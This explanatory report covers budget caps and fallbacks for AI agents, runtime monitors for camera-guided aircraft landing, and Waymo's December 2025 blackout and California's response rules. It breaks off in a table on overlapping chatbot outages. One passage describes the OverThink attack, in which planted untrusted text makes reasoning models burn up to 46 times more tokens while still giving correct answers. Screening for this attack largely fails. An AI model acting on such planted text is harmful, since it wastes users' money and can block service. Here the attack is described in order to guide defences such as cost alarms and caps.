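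Khan's default estimate set aside four to six times the actual cost, so an agent can be refused a call that it could have afforded. Parallel agents can overspend a shared balance. If five of them check the same remaining $0.50 at once and each then spends $0.40, all five pass the check and spend $2 in total. To prevent this, the program has to update the balance before the next agent can read it. Khan also warns that some providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the ordinary output limit doesn't cover. For those models, the customer also needs the provider's own limit on reasoning.

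If an agent could predict an overrun, its user could intervene early. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to estimate at each step how many more resources they would need, and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. How well the agents did the tasks correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with how well they made these estimates, though training improved the estimates.

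### Inputs that raise the cost without changing the answer

Some inputs make a model do far more work while its output still looks normal. In 2020, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called these inputs "sponge examples". *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that sponge examples raised energy use and delay roughly 30-fold in language-processing models, and that a single input increased a commercial translation service's response time from about 1 millisecond to several seconds. As a defence, Shumailov and colleagues proposed measuring how much time or energy ordinary inputs need and stopping any input that exceeds a threshold. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) notes that sponge examples threaten availability as well as increasing energy use.

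*OverThink* (2025) demonstrates a similar attack on reasoning models that process text from untrusted sources. The attack increased the number of reasoning tokens by up to 46 times on one set of questions and up to 12.7 times for coding agents, while preserving the expected answers. Filtering the text, paraphrasing it and using software to screen it for malicious instructions were largely ineffective.

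A team that monitors only the accuracy of answers won't detect either attack, so it also needs alarms on the cost and duration of each request. A cap on the cost of each request limits the loss. If an attack multiplies the cost of a 2-cent request by 46, the request would cost 92 cents without a cap and 10 cents with a 10-cent cap. But the user might then get no answer, so an attacker may still be able to block the service.

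### A worked budget

Suppose a company gives a coding agent 1,000 tasks a month. Half of them cost less than $5, and the costs follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the costs form a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.8. These are assumptions, but the resulting average is close to the $6.86 that Artificial Analysis measured for Gemini 4 Neon:

expected cost = 5 × e^(0.8² / 2) = $6.89

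99th-percentile cost = 5 × e^(2.326 × 0.8) = $32

The share of tasks that exceed a cap C is 1 − Φ(ln(C / 5) / 0.8), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 1,000 tasks this gives:

| Cap per task | Unfinished tasks | Total cost | Part spent on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $6,890 | $0 |
| $32 | 10 | $6,770 | $320 |
| $20 | 42 | $6,510 | $840 |
| $10 | 193 | $5,560 | $1,930 |

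The $10 cap reduces the bill by 19% but leaves 19% of the tasks unfinished, so a finished task still costs $6.89 on average. This calculation assumes that every task would eventually succeed. Caps save much more when the expensive runs are making no progress, as many were in the experiment by Nabi and colleagues. If ten more tasks got stuck in loops and each cost $500 before anyone noticed, they would add $5,000 to the bill. A $20 cap would reduce that to $200.

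A real budget should use the company's own records, though even 1,000 past tasks include only about ten above the 99th percentile. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) shows that a cheap trial can help predict the cost of a new kind of task, and that a more careful task description can sometimes reduce that cost.

### What the system does at the cap

The budget also has to specify what happens to the 42 tasks that reach the $20 cap. If a partial result is useful, the system can return it, clearly marked as incomplete. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, automatically submits the edits it has made when it reaches its cost limit. The program that Nabi and colleagues used was more wasteful. If a reply took the run past its cap, the program ended the run without testing the repair in that reply, although the tokens had already been used.

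A task that still needs doing can go to a person or a cheaper system. The handover should include the work so far, the failed attempts and the amount spent, so that the person or system taking over doesn't repeat the same steps. The same agent shouldn't get another $20 and start again, because repeated restarts would leave total spending unlimited.

Spending limits are hardest to handle when they stop an agent partway through a series of actions. A travel-booking agent that stops after booking a flight but before booking the hotel leaves the customer worse off than if it had never started. The system then has to cancel the flight or get a person to finish the booking. Conventional code should do the cancelling so that the cleanup doesn't depend on a model that has reached its limit. The system should delay actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, until the rest of the work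 is complete, or ask for approval first.

Cleanup and handover need money too. If the coding agent stops new work at $18 and keeps $2 in reserve, the number of unfinished tasks rises from 42 to about 55. The company's requirement might then read:

"Each task may cost at most $20, including input, hidden reasoning, tools, parallel agents and retries. The agent works on a separate copy of the code. It starts no new work after spending $18, making 150 model calls or failing the same tool call three times. At any of these limits, the system saves the agent's copy, leaves the main version unchanged and sends a developer a summary within one minute. Each month, at least 70% of tasks, counting unfinished ones as failures, must end in a change that passes the project's tests."

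## Switching to a backup in time during camera-guided landing

If an aircraft's guidance fails on final approach, a backup has to take over within seconds. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025), work supported by Airbus, presents two parts of a landing system: a neural network that locates a runway in camera images, and a check that rejects the network's output when it doesn't fit the runway's known shape.

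### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

The usual design for such a takeover is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. A complex component does the job well, but nobody can fully verify it. A runtime monitor checks whether the system is approaching an unsafe state, and if so, a switch gives control to a simpler, verified backup.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha also co-authored, gives a safety proof for one version of the design. The proof assumes a set of states in which the backup always has a safe action that keeps the system in the set. The switch to the backup therefore has to happen before the system leaves the set. For example, an aircraft can usually climb away from 100 metres above the ground, but not when it is about to hit a tree.

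For aircraft, the standards organization ASTM International publishes a version of this design as F3269. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), the 2021 edition and its predecessor were the first recommendations for certifying such systems. The complex component can also be a human pilot, as in the automatic ground-collision avoidance system Auto GCAS, where conventional software takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

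Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that the monitor, switch and backup need stronger evidence of correctness than the complex component, and that the monitor needs inputs engineers can trust. For example, if the monitor used images that the learned component had already processed, a processing error could mislead both.

### From runway corners to a position

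The camera system's network marks the four corners of the runway in the image. A conventional program then uses the corners' real-world coordinates to calculate the position and orientation from which a camera would see them in those places.

For each corner, the network gives every cell of a coarse grid a score, converts the scores to probabilities and averages the cells' positions, weighted by those probabilities. If two neighbouring cells lie at 0.50 and 0.52 of the image's width and have probabilities of 25% and 75%, the estimate is 0.515. Averaging lets the network place a corner between cells, to within less than a pixel.

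The network also predicts how uncertain it is, as a standard deviation σ for each of the eight coordinates. The training images have no correct values for σ, so the network learns them through its loss. Apart from a constant, the loss for one coordinate is:

loss = error² / (2σ²) + ln σ

For an error of 2 pixels, the loss is 2.00 if σ is 1, 1.19 if σ is 2, and 1.51 if σ is 4. Training therefore penalizes a σ that is too small or too large for the actual error.

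Predictions are calibrated if errors occur as often as the predicted distributions imply. About 68% of errors should be smaller than one σ, and about 95% smaller than two. Valentin and colleagues compared predicted and actual frequencies over the whole range of probabilities, using images not used in training. They also checked that σ was small where possible, because a network that predicted the same large σ for every image could be calibrated on average without identifying the bad images.

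The researchers used 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation, with different runways, distances, angles and lighting. They tested three standard image networks, each with a conventional output layer and with the averaging method:

| Network | Mean error, conventional output | Mean error, averaging |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 pixels | 0.80 pixels |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 pixels | 0.65 pixels |
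| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 pixels | 0.50 pixels |

All the networks processed 30 to 60 images per second on a consumer laptop. For the remaining tests, the researchers used ResNet18 with averaging. Its typical σ was about one pixel, close to its actual error. The network was slightly overconfident, so they suggest increasing σ by about 20% for safety-critical use.

These results cover only the network's part of the task. The researchers cropped every image around the runway beforehand, so a real aircraft would need another component to find the runway first. They report errors in pixels rather than metres and call for further tests on real-world images.

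### Rejecting corners that don't fit together

A small σ is weak evidence that an estimate is right. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, points out that predicted uncertainty becomes less reliable when inputs differ from the training data, which is when an independent check matters most. In unfamiliar conditions, the network could misplace a corner and still output a small σ.

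Valentin and colleagues therefore adapted a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can check whether their signals agree. Four runway corners give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so there are two spare measurements. The check has four steps:

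1. Find the position and orientation that fit the corners best, giving less weight to coordinates with a large σ.
2. Calculate where the corners should appear from there.
3. Divide each difference from the network's output by its σ, square the results and add them up, with a correction for how the fit itself reduces the differences.
4. Reject the image if the sum exceeds a threshold.

If the errors follow the predicted distributions, the sum has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The probability that it exceeds a threshold t by chance is then e^(−t/2), so a threshold of 13.8 rejects one good image in 1,000. If the true errors are 20% larger than σ predicts, the sum grows by a factor of 1.2², or 1.44. The check then rejects e^(−13.8/2.88), or 0.8%, of good images, eight times as many as intended. Increasing σ corrects this, but increasing it too far would let more faulty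 images pass.

In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, and no possible aircraft position fitted all four corners. To test the check, the researchers simulated the same mistake on all validation images. The sums for faulty and normal cases were clearly separate. But the researchers reported no detection rate and tested only this large error. They also didn't connect the check to a backup, so the study doesn't show that an aircraft could recover in time.

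The check can also miss large errors if they affect all the corners in the same way. If the network marked the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, they would fit together perfectly and give the wrong position. A very large σ can hide a fault too, because it makes the sum small, so a requirement for this system should limit σ as well as the sum.

Satellite navigation adds a second safeguard, the protection level. This is a calculated bound that the true position error should exceed only with a specified, very small probability, even if a fault goes undetected. If the bound is larger than the error the landing can tolerate, the aircraft must not rely on the position estimate. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) points out that earlier work on camera-based landing provided fault detection but no such bound.

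### How long the monitor can wait

A monitor that detects every fault is still useless if it does so too late. The backup can prevent an accident only if:

detection time + decision time + switching time + recovery time < time left before the hazard

The detection time starts when the fault begins to affect the steering, so it includes any period when the error is too small for the check to reject. The switching time ends when the backup has control, and the recovery time ends when the aircraft is out of danger. Each term must be a worst-case value, because the slowest switch might coincide with the most urgent fault.

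The numbers in this example are invented. An aircraft flies at 60 metres per second and its computer checks ten images per second. A fault puts it on a path that would take it below a safe height in 8 seconds, or 480 metres. Deciding takes 0.1 seconds, switching 0.4 seconds and climbing away 6 seconds. That leaves less than 1.5 seconds, or 90 metres of flight, for detection.

If the system switched after one bad image, it would detect a sudden fault within 0.1 seconds. But a two-minute approach involves 1,200 images, and with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, an average of 1.2 good images per approach would fail the check. If false alarms were independent, requiring three bad images in a row would cut false switches to about one per million approaches. Consecutive images are nearly identical, however, so glare that spoils one will probably spoil the next. The table's figures are based on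 an assumed 80% chance that the image after a false alarm will cause another.

| Bad images in a row | Detection time | Distance flown | Total time | False switches per 1,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 6 m | 6.6 s | 240 |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 30 m | 7.0 s | 98 |
| 10 | 1.0 s | 60 m | 7.5 s | 32 |
| 14 | 1.4 s | 84 m | 7.9 s | 13 |
| 20 | 2.0 s | 120 m | 8.5 s | 3.5 |
| 26 | 2.6 s | 156 m | 9.1 s | 0.9 |

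The monitor can wait for at most 14 images and still meet the deadline, but with that wait the aircraft unnecessarily abandons 1.3% of its approaches. If the availability requirement permits only one false switch per 1,000 approaches, the monitor has to wait for 26 images, and the recovery ends more than a second too late. The designers would then have to improve the network, speed up the recovery or stop relying on the camera at a greater height. If the backup is a pilot who needs 4 seconds to take over, the total time is 10.2 seconds even if the monitor switches after a single bad image.

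Another weakness of a rule that counts consecutive bad images is that one good image resets the count. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar problem in the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle", "other" and "unknown", so it never established her path. A rule that requires ten bad images out of the last 14 would tolerate a few good ones. The aircraft could also ignore each rejected image immediately and steer by its motion sensors while the monitor waits for confirmation.

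### Specifying what the backup must still achieve

The backup needs goals of its own, and engineers can write them in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The symbol □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and ∨ means "or". One goal is weaker than another if it permits everything the other permits and more. For a landing, an ordered set of goals might be:

1. ◇ planned: the aircraft eventually lands on the planned runway.
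2. ◇ (planned ∨ other): it eventually lands there or on another runway.
3. ◇ (planned ∨ other ∨ holding): it eventually does one of these or reaches a safe height where it can circle.

The last goal resembles the minimal risk condition of an automated road vehicle. A separate rule, such as "always stay above the minimum safe height until a runway is confirmed", would apply in every mode.

*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) presents a method for finding weaker specifications automatically. The specifications are written in a form of temporal logic that separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees about the system. If the guarantees are achievable under the assumptions, a program can generate a controller that meets them. But once an assumption turns out to be false, the controller no longer has to meet the guarantees.

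One example is a controller that shares a data connection between two devices. It must eventually grant every request, never serve both devices at once, and grant no access while the connection is locked. The original specification assumes □ unlocked, meaning that the connection is never locked. When somebody locked it, an earlier repair method deleted both this assumption and the rule against access during a lock. A milder repair assumes □◇ unlocked, meaning that the connection always eventually becomes unlocked again, so the controller can still meet all the guarantees.

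The method ranks versions by the strength of their achievable guarantees and breaks ties by how little their assumptions change. This doesn't always produce a single order. Suppose a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, and both conditions occur at once. Dropping either rule resolves the conflict, and logic alone can't rank the two solutions. Ranking them takes an engineer who knows that the pump could ignite the methane.

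In all five case studies, the method found a specification that kept every original guarantee, and it did better than simply deleting rules. For the mine pump, however, it examined more than 4,500 candidates. Georgescu and colleagues say the method is too slow to use during operation, so engineers have to anticipate failures and prepare the degraded modes in advance.

Keeping every guarantee can also give a false sense of security, because "eventually" has no deadline. If a landing system assumes only that valid camera estimates will eventually return, its specification permits the aircraft to wait for an hour. Each mode therefore also needs time limits, such as "the backup has control within 0.5 seconds of the tenth bad image in a row".

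### Shared blind spots, false alarms and missing fallbacks

The strictest use of the design requires a monitor that detects every failure of a learned component in all operating conditions, and Fenn and colleagues doubt that this is possible. Many monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs are also learned, so they may fail on the same images. Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers can't assume two differently designed systems fail independently, because some scenes are difficult for any system.

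Their answer is to look for hazards that a monitor can check without learned perception. For example, if a drone is safe anywhere inside a permitted area, a conventional navigation system can check its position and steer it back if it leaves. The runway check only partly qualifies, because it uses conventional geometry but takes both the corners and σ from the network it is supposed to check. Comparing the result with satellite navigation could catch the parallel-runway error, but cameras are most useful when satellite signals are jammed or weak.

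Simple monitors also tend to intervene too often. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier system for cars in which a conventional laser-based detector checks for obstacles that the learned system has missed. The detector is certain to find an obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, but its only response is a full stop, and it can slow the car even when the learned system is working correctly. In their new design, the monitor first sends the learned system the limits it has violated and requests another plan. The backup takes over only if the new plan also fails the check. This should reduce unnecessary stops, but the second attempt has to fit within the deadline. False alarms are especially harmful if the switch works only one way, as in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where the backup keeps control until the operation ends.

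Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the work among several layers, as nuclear power stations do. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it running within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops it if the others fail. The limitation system doesn't have to be perfect, since it is there to make emergency shutdowns rare. In a vehicle, a middle layer with its own learned perception could handle most problems gently, leaving a crude but well-verified backup for the rest. The safety argument would then depend mainly on the backup and require only modest confidence in the learned parts.

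The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned a study that also supports monitors, with reservations. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) describes three kinds:

- Environment monitors check that the inputs and surroundings are within the range the system was designed for. For a landing, this could include visibility and distance to the runway.
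- Health monitors look for signs of trouble inside the learned component, such as a large σ.
- Behaviour monitors check that the output stays within safe limits, such as a maximum rate of descent.

The study distinguishes the region where the system is safe from the region where testing has shown it to be effective. Normal operation should stay inside both, and the monitors should intervene when the system is about to leave either. Behaviour monitors only need to detect a dangerous output, not calculate the correct one.

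NCC Group warns against relying heavily on monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs, and against treating a model's confidence value as a probability. The runway check treats σ that way. The calibration test supports doing so for images like the 1,261 in the validation set, but not for rare conditions missing from the set.

The study also concedes that a learned component will seldom have a conventional replacement, because engineers would have used the conventional system if there were one. The fallback is therefore usually a person, who needs time to understand the situation. Landing is easier than most cases because an aircraft can normally climb away and try again. But if fog covers the runway and satellite signals are jammed, climbing away only postpones the problem. The requirement should also set conditions for starting a camera-guided approach, such as having enough fuel to reach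 an airport where the aircraft can land without the camera.

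## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Hundreds of robotaxis can depend on the same backup, whereas the backup in a camera-guided landing serves one aircraft. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service. When a car's software can't determine the safest action, it sends a question to a remote employee, who gives advice but doesn't steer. During a power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars sent far more questions than usual, and many of them blocked traffic while they waited for answers.

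### What happened that day

A fire at a substation cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the city, and many traffic signals went dark. Fortune described videos of Waymo cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Some were in the middle, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo (2026) gave the most detailed figures in a 30 January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had declined to give the commission these numbers three weeks earlier, citing trade secrets. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds that, under the commission's definition, a car could not end without outside help. The car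 eventually drove on in over 96% of these cases, and somebody had to retrieve it in the rest.

Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), wrongly give the number of stops as the number of cars. The count also includes some stops in ordinary congestion. Waymo didn't publish how long the stops lasted, although the commission had asked.

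| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic signals go dark |
| About 2:30 p.m. | The city's complaint line receives its first call about a stalled Waymo |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote staff rise far above the usual volume |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service |

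The source for the 2:30 call is a news report reposted by Lightsource, and the other times come from Waymo's filing. The company maintains that its cars had no notable problems in the first hours. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began almost immediately. Hourly counts of requests and stops could show which account is right, but Waymo hasn't released them.

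According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed 40 minutes, and firefighters were blocked on the way to two fires, including the substation fire. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets.

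### How a backlog forms

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. The software sometimes requests a "confirmation check" from a remote employee before the car crosses. The blackout caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog left cars standing. The figure of 7,000 doesn't show how often this happened, because it would presumably include any car that waited ten minutes and then crossed.

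In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), some outside experts initially speculated that the blackout had interrupted the cellular connection between the cars and the remote staff. Waymo's filing instead attributes the delays to the volume of requests. The evidence for this comes only from Waymo, but a simple calculation shows that the explanation is plausible.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 800 cars are in the blackout area and 60 remote employees each clear two requests a minute, or 120 a minute in total. Once all 60 are busy, stopped cars start moving again at a rate of 120 a minute. The number of stopped cars then grows until the moving cars also send 120 requests a minute. If each moving car sends one every 5 minutes, this takes 600 moving cars, so the other 200 are standing still. In general, when all the employees are busy:

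cars standing still = 800 − 120 × minutes of driving between requests

The average length of a stop is the number of cars standing still divided by the rate at which they start moving again.

| Driving time between requests | Requests per minute | Cars standing still | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 13 | 7 | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 76 | 38 | 30 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 120 | 200 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
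| 2 minutes | 120 | 560 | 4 minutes 40 seconds |

On an ordinary day, with one request per car per hour, only about seven of the 60 employees are busy at a time, so the company has about nine times as many as an ordinary day requires. If the cars' requests were independent, random variation would almost never raise the rate from 13 a minute to 120. But a blackout is a common cause of requests, because every car meets dark signals on the same evening. The company would need at least 160 employees on duty to keep stops at 30 seconds when each car sends a request every 2 minutes.

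The company could also run fewer cars or reduce how often they request help. If each car requests help every 2 minutes, 60 employees can support about 300 cars without a backlog. If the cars sent requests a fifth as often, the same staff could support all 800. A fallback shared by many cars therefore needs a limit on the number of cars and how often they may need it, as well as a minimum number of staff.

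The calculation also shows a weakness in the commission's measure. With a request every 5 minutes, a quarter of the fleet is standing still, but the measure excludes most of the stops because they are shorter than 120 seconds.

Real backlogs can grow faster than this one. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays spiral. Suppose the 200 stopped cars cause enough congestion that the others need help every 4 minutes instead of every 5. The number of stopped cars then rises to 320, which causes more congestion and more requests. The order of the queue matters too, because a car that blocks an ambulance needs an answer sooner than one waiting at an empty crossing.

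KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. If the 70 operators cover all shifts, fewer were on duty at any one time. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of operators to cars in service. Chinmay Jain, a product director, replied that Waymo analyzes demand in detail and can add remote assistance when necessary. On 20 December, any increase came too late or was too small to prevent the backlog.

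### Is a car that stops in a traffic lane in a safe state?

An automated vehicle that can't continue driving has to reach a minimal risk condition. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules it adopted in April 2026, defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The definition doesn't specify where the car may stop, so a car standing in a traffic lane with its hazard lights on could meet it, even while blocking an ambulance.

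Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard for an acceptable stop, and he wants that standard in SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the levels of driving automation. Level 3 requires a person in the driver's seat who is ready to take over, while level 4 requires the system to handle its own failures. Smith would classify a car as level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote advice. If it pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better classification. The classification matters because California allows companies to test cars with an empty driver's seat only if they certify the cars as level 4 or 5.

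Waymo could argue that the cars were not in a minimal risk condition, since their trips hadn't ended and nearly all of them later drove on. In that case, no requirement would apply to the pause. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to describe how a car comes to a controlled stop after a dangerous system failure, including how it moves away from active lanes "to the extent practicable". A car that is working as designed and waiting for an answer hasn't failed in this sense, so it could wait in the lane indefinitely.

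Part of the disagreement is about whether to assess one car or the whole fleet. For a single car at a confusing intersection, waiting is probably safer than guessing. When hundreds of cars wait, the danger shifts to people who need an ambulance or fire engine, and a definition based on crash risk doesn't include them.

A timeout would limit the pause. For example, if no answer arrives within 30 seconds, the car could treat the intersection as a four-way stop and cross if its sensors show a clear path. Otherwise, it could pull over. The designers would have to show that both actions are safe enough without human advice. Pulling over may be impossible once traffic surrounds the car, so the software would have to choose a place to wait before the car reaches the intersection.

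### A failure of management, software or both

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once. In his view, Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems.

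Waymo's own timeline supports part of this criticism, since the suspension came about 55 minutes after the surge in requests. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo told the hearing that it delayed because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. The first reason explains why Waymo didn't cancel trips in progress, but the company could still have stopped accepting new ones.

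However, Koopman's label leaves out the software's part in the backlog. The software determined how often the cars sent requests for help, and the same staff might have kept up if there had been fewer. Waymo acknowledges that it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment and is only now adapting them to its current scale.

Waymo has announced changes to its software and operations. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests about dark signals. A sudden rise in these requests triggers an internal alert, which shortens the detection time, just as a faster monitor would in the landing system. The company also reports more training for hotline staff, a system for handling urgent problems first, and better staffing during major incidents. At the March hearing, its representative couldn't say how many people it had added.

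Judging by the invented example, fewer requests would help most, but the change may make the cars less safe. If remote employees sometimes prevented bad decisions, cars that no longer send those requests will make some of them. Neither of Waymo's two accounts gives the share of requests in which an employee told the car to wait, so outsiders can't judge how much the checks improved safety. Waymo also hasn't publicly shown that the new system works with hundreds of cars in a simulated blackout.

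An earthquake would be a harder test because it could cut the cellular connection as well as the power. Additional staff can't help cars that have no connection, so each car also needs a fallback that works without one. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman argues that regulators should now require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, also want extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size.

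### California's limits of 30 seconds and two minutes

California had already passed a law on robotaxis and emergency services in 2024. Its text, available on FindLaw, took effect on 1 July 2026. The DMV's rules of April 2026 turn the law's duties into statements that a company must certify when it applies for a permit. For driverless cars under 10,001 pounds, they contain three time limits:

| | Emergency phone line | Voice link in the car | Restricted area |
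|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | An official calls | An official near the car makes a request through the device | The company receives an official's message |
| Clock stops | A remote employee picks up | The official reaches a remote employee | The company issues direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area |
| Limit | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Still without a limit | Time until the car moves | Time until the car moves | Time until the cars have left |

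These limits are more precise than many industrial requirements. The employee who answers must have "situational awareness" of the car, so a recorded greeting or an uninformed receptionist doesn't count as an answer. The company must also have staff who can immobilize the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs. The limits apply to every call rather than a percentile of calls, with no exception for blackouts or busy periods.

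The definitions don't specify what situational awareness includes, or whether the 30 seconds start when the official dials or when the phone rings. A larger gap is that all three clocks measure the company's first response and stop before the road is clear. An employee could answer the call after 10 seconds and take half an hour to move the car without exceeding either 30-second limit.

The DMV weakened its rule on restricted areas while drafting it. In the April 2025 version, California DMV (2025) defined such an area as one where the operation of autonomous vehicles "is prohibited". In January, California DMV (2026) redefined it as an area that the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid. The regulation's two-minute limit now applies only to issuing that order, so a company that does so after ten seconds complies with the limit even if its cars remain in the area for an hour. In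 its announcement of the final rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), California DMV describes a stricter duty, under which any car inside the area "must exit" and violations may lead to restrictions or suspension.

### How the state checks compliance

The main evidence of compliance is the company's own certification. Under the 2024 law, the DMV may not renew or reinstate a permit, or approve a larger operating area, unless the company certifies that it meets the requirements for phone lines and voice links. That condition doesn't cover the two-minute limit, but the DMV's application rules require companies to certify that they meet all three limits. A deployment permit has no expiry date, so a company that doesn't change its service may not have to certify again for years.

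The rules don't require companies to report how quickly they answer calls. After an incident, the DMV can demand information and can then restrict the fleet's size, area or hours, or suspend the permit. It has also blocked Waymo from state freeways, though over incidents in construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The state could check the 30-second limits cheaply by making unannounced test calls, including several at once, but the rules don't provide for this.

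Companies must report "vehicle immobilizations" every quarter. The DMV counts a stop in an active lane as an immobilization only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Over 96% of the stops on 20 December ended when the car drove on, so they would not count. A repeat of the blackout could produce more than 1,500 long stops but only about 60 reportable immobilizations. The utilities commission separately counts stops over 120 seconds, and that count would still include the others. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the new DMV rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged.

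### Would the rules have prevented the jams?

The dispatcher's 53 minutes on hold would have violated the 30-second limit. If Waymo had met the limit, officials could have reported the cars that were blocking emergency vehicles, and the ambulance might have lost less than 40 minutes. But officials call about a car only after it has become an obstacle. The fire department told the hearing that even after a call, remote operators sometimes can't move the car, and firefighters have to do it themselves.

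The limit also doesn't apply to the requests that caused the backlog, because those came from cars. Meeting it could make the backlog worse if a company moved employees from the cars to the phones. In the invented example, moving 10 of the 60 employees to the hotline would cut the number of requests cleared from 120 to 100 a minute. If each car sent a request every 5 minutes, the number of cars standing still would rise from 200 to 300.

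The two-minute rule would have been more likely to prevent the jams if an official had used it early. A message at 3 p.m. covering the blackout area would have forced Waymo to direct its cars out two hours before the surge Waymo describes. The same message at 5:30 p.m. would have helped less, since cars have to cross dark intersections to leave. If each of the 800 cars in the example crossed ten dark signals on its way out and asked for help at half of them, 60 employees would need 33 minutes to clear the resulting 4,000 requests, even without a backlog. The rule also makes the city responsible for noticing the problem, although only Waymo can see how many requests are waiting.

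Neither rule limits how long a car may wait for remote help. The DMV requires companies to describe how they assign requests, how they decide how many remote assistants to have available, and what their response times are. It doesn't set a minimum number of assistants or a maximum wait. A requirement aimed at the December failure might read:

"When a car stops in a traffic lane to request remote help, it must be moving again or out of the lane within 60 seconds in 99% of cases and within three minutes in all cases. The company shows this twice a year in a simulation in which every car in the city requests help every two minutes for three hours. If the wait exceeds 60 seconds for more than 1% of requests in any ten-minute period, the company stops accepting new trips in the area until the backlog clears."

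This would also need a minimum quality of advice. An employee who approves every request without looking at the camera images can clear them much faster, so the simulation should include intersections where the correct answer is to wait.

On 4 July 2026, three days after the law took effect, Waymo cars again blocked streets in San Francisco after the Independence Day fireworks. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* reports that cars ran out of battery power and stopped in the road. More remote advisers couldn't have made those cars move, because they needed tow trucks or an earlier order to charge. A company therefore also has to plan its towing and charging for simultaneous failures. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for new standards. According to EVwire, these would require companies to remove disabled cars from traffic lanes quickly,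 share live data with local agencies, and show through tests and exercises that they are ready for major events before they deploy their cars.

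## The overlapping ChatGPT, Claude and Grok outages of 3 September 2026

A company that depends on a language model can sign up with a second supplier and switch when the first one fails. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had outages at the same time, so a company that used one of them as the backup for another could have lost both. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which run the three services, each gave a different cause, and reports over the next day found no confirmed link between the outages.

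### What failed, and when

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
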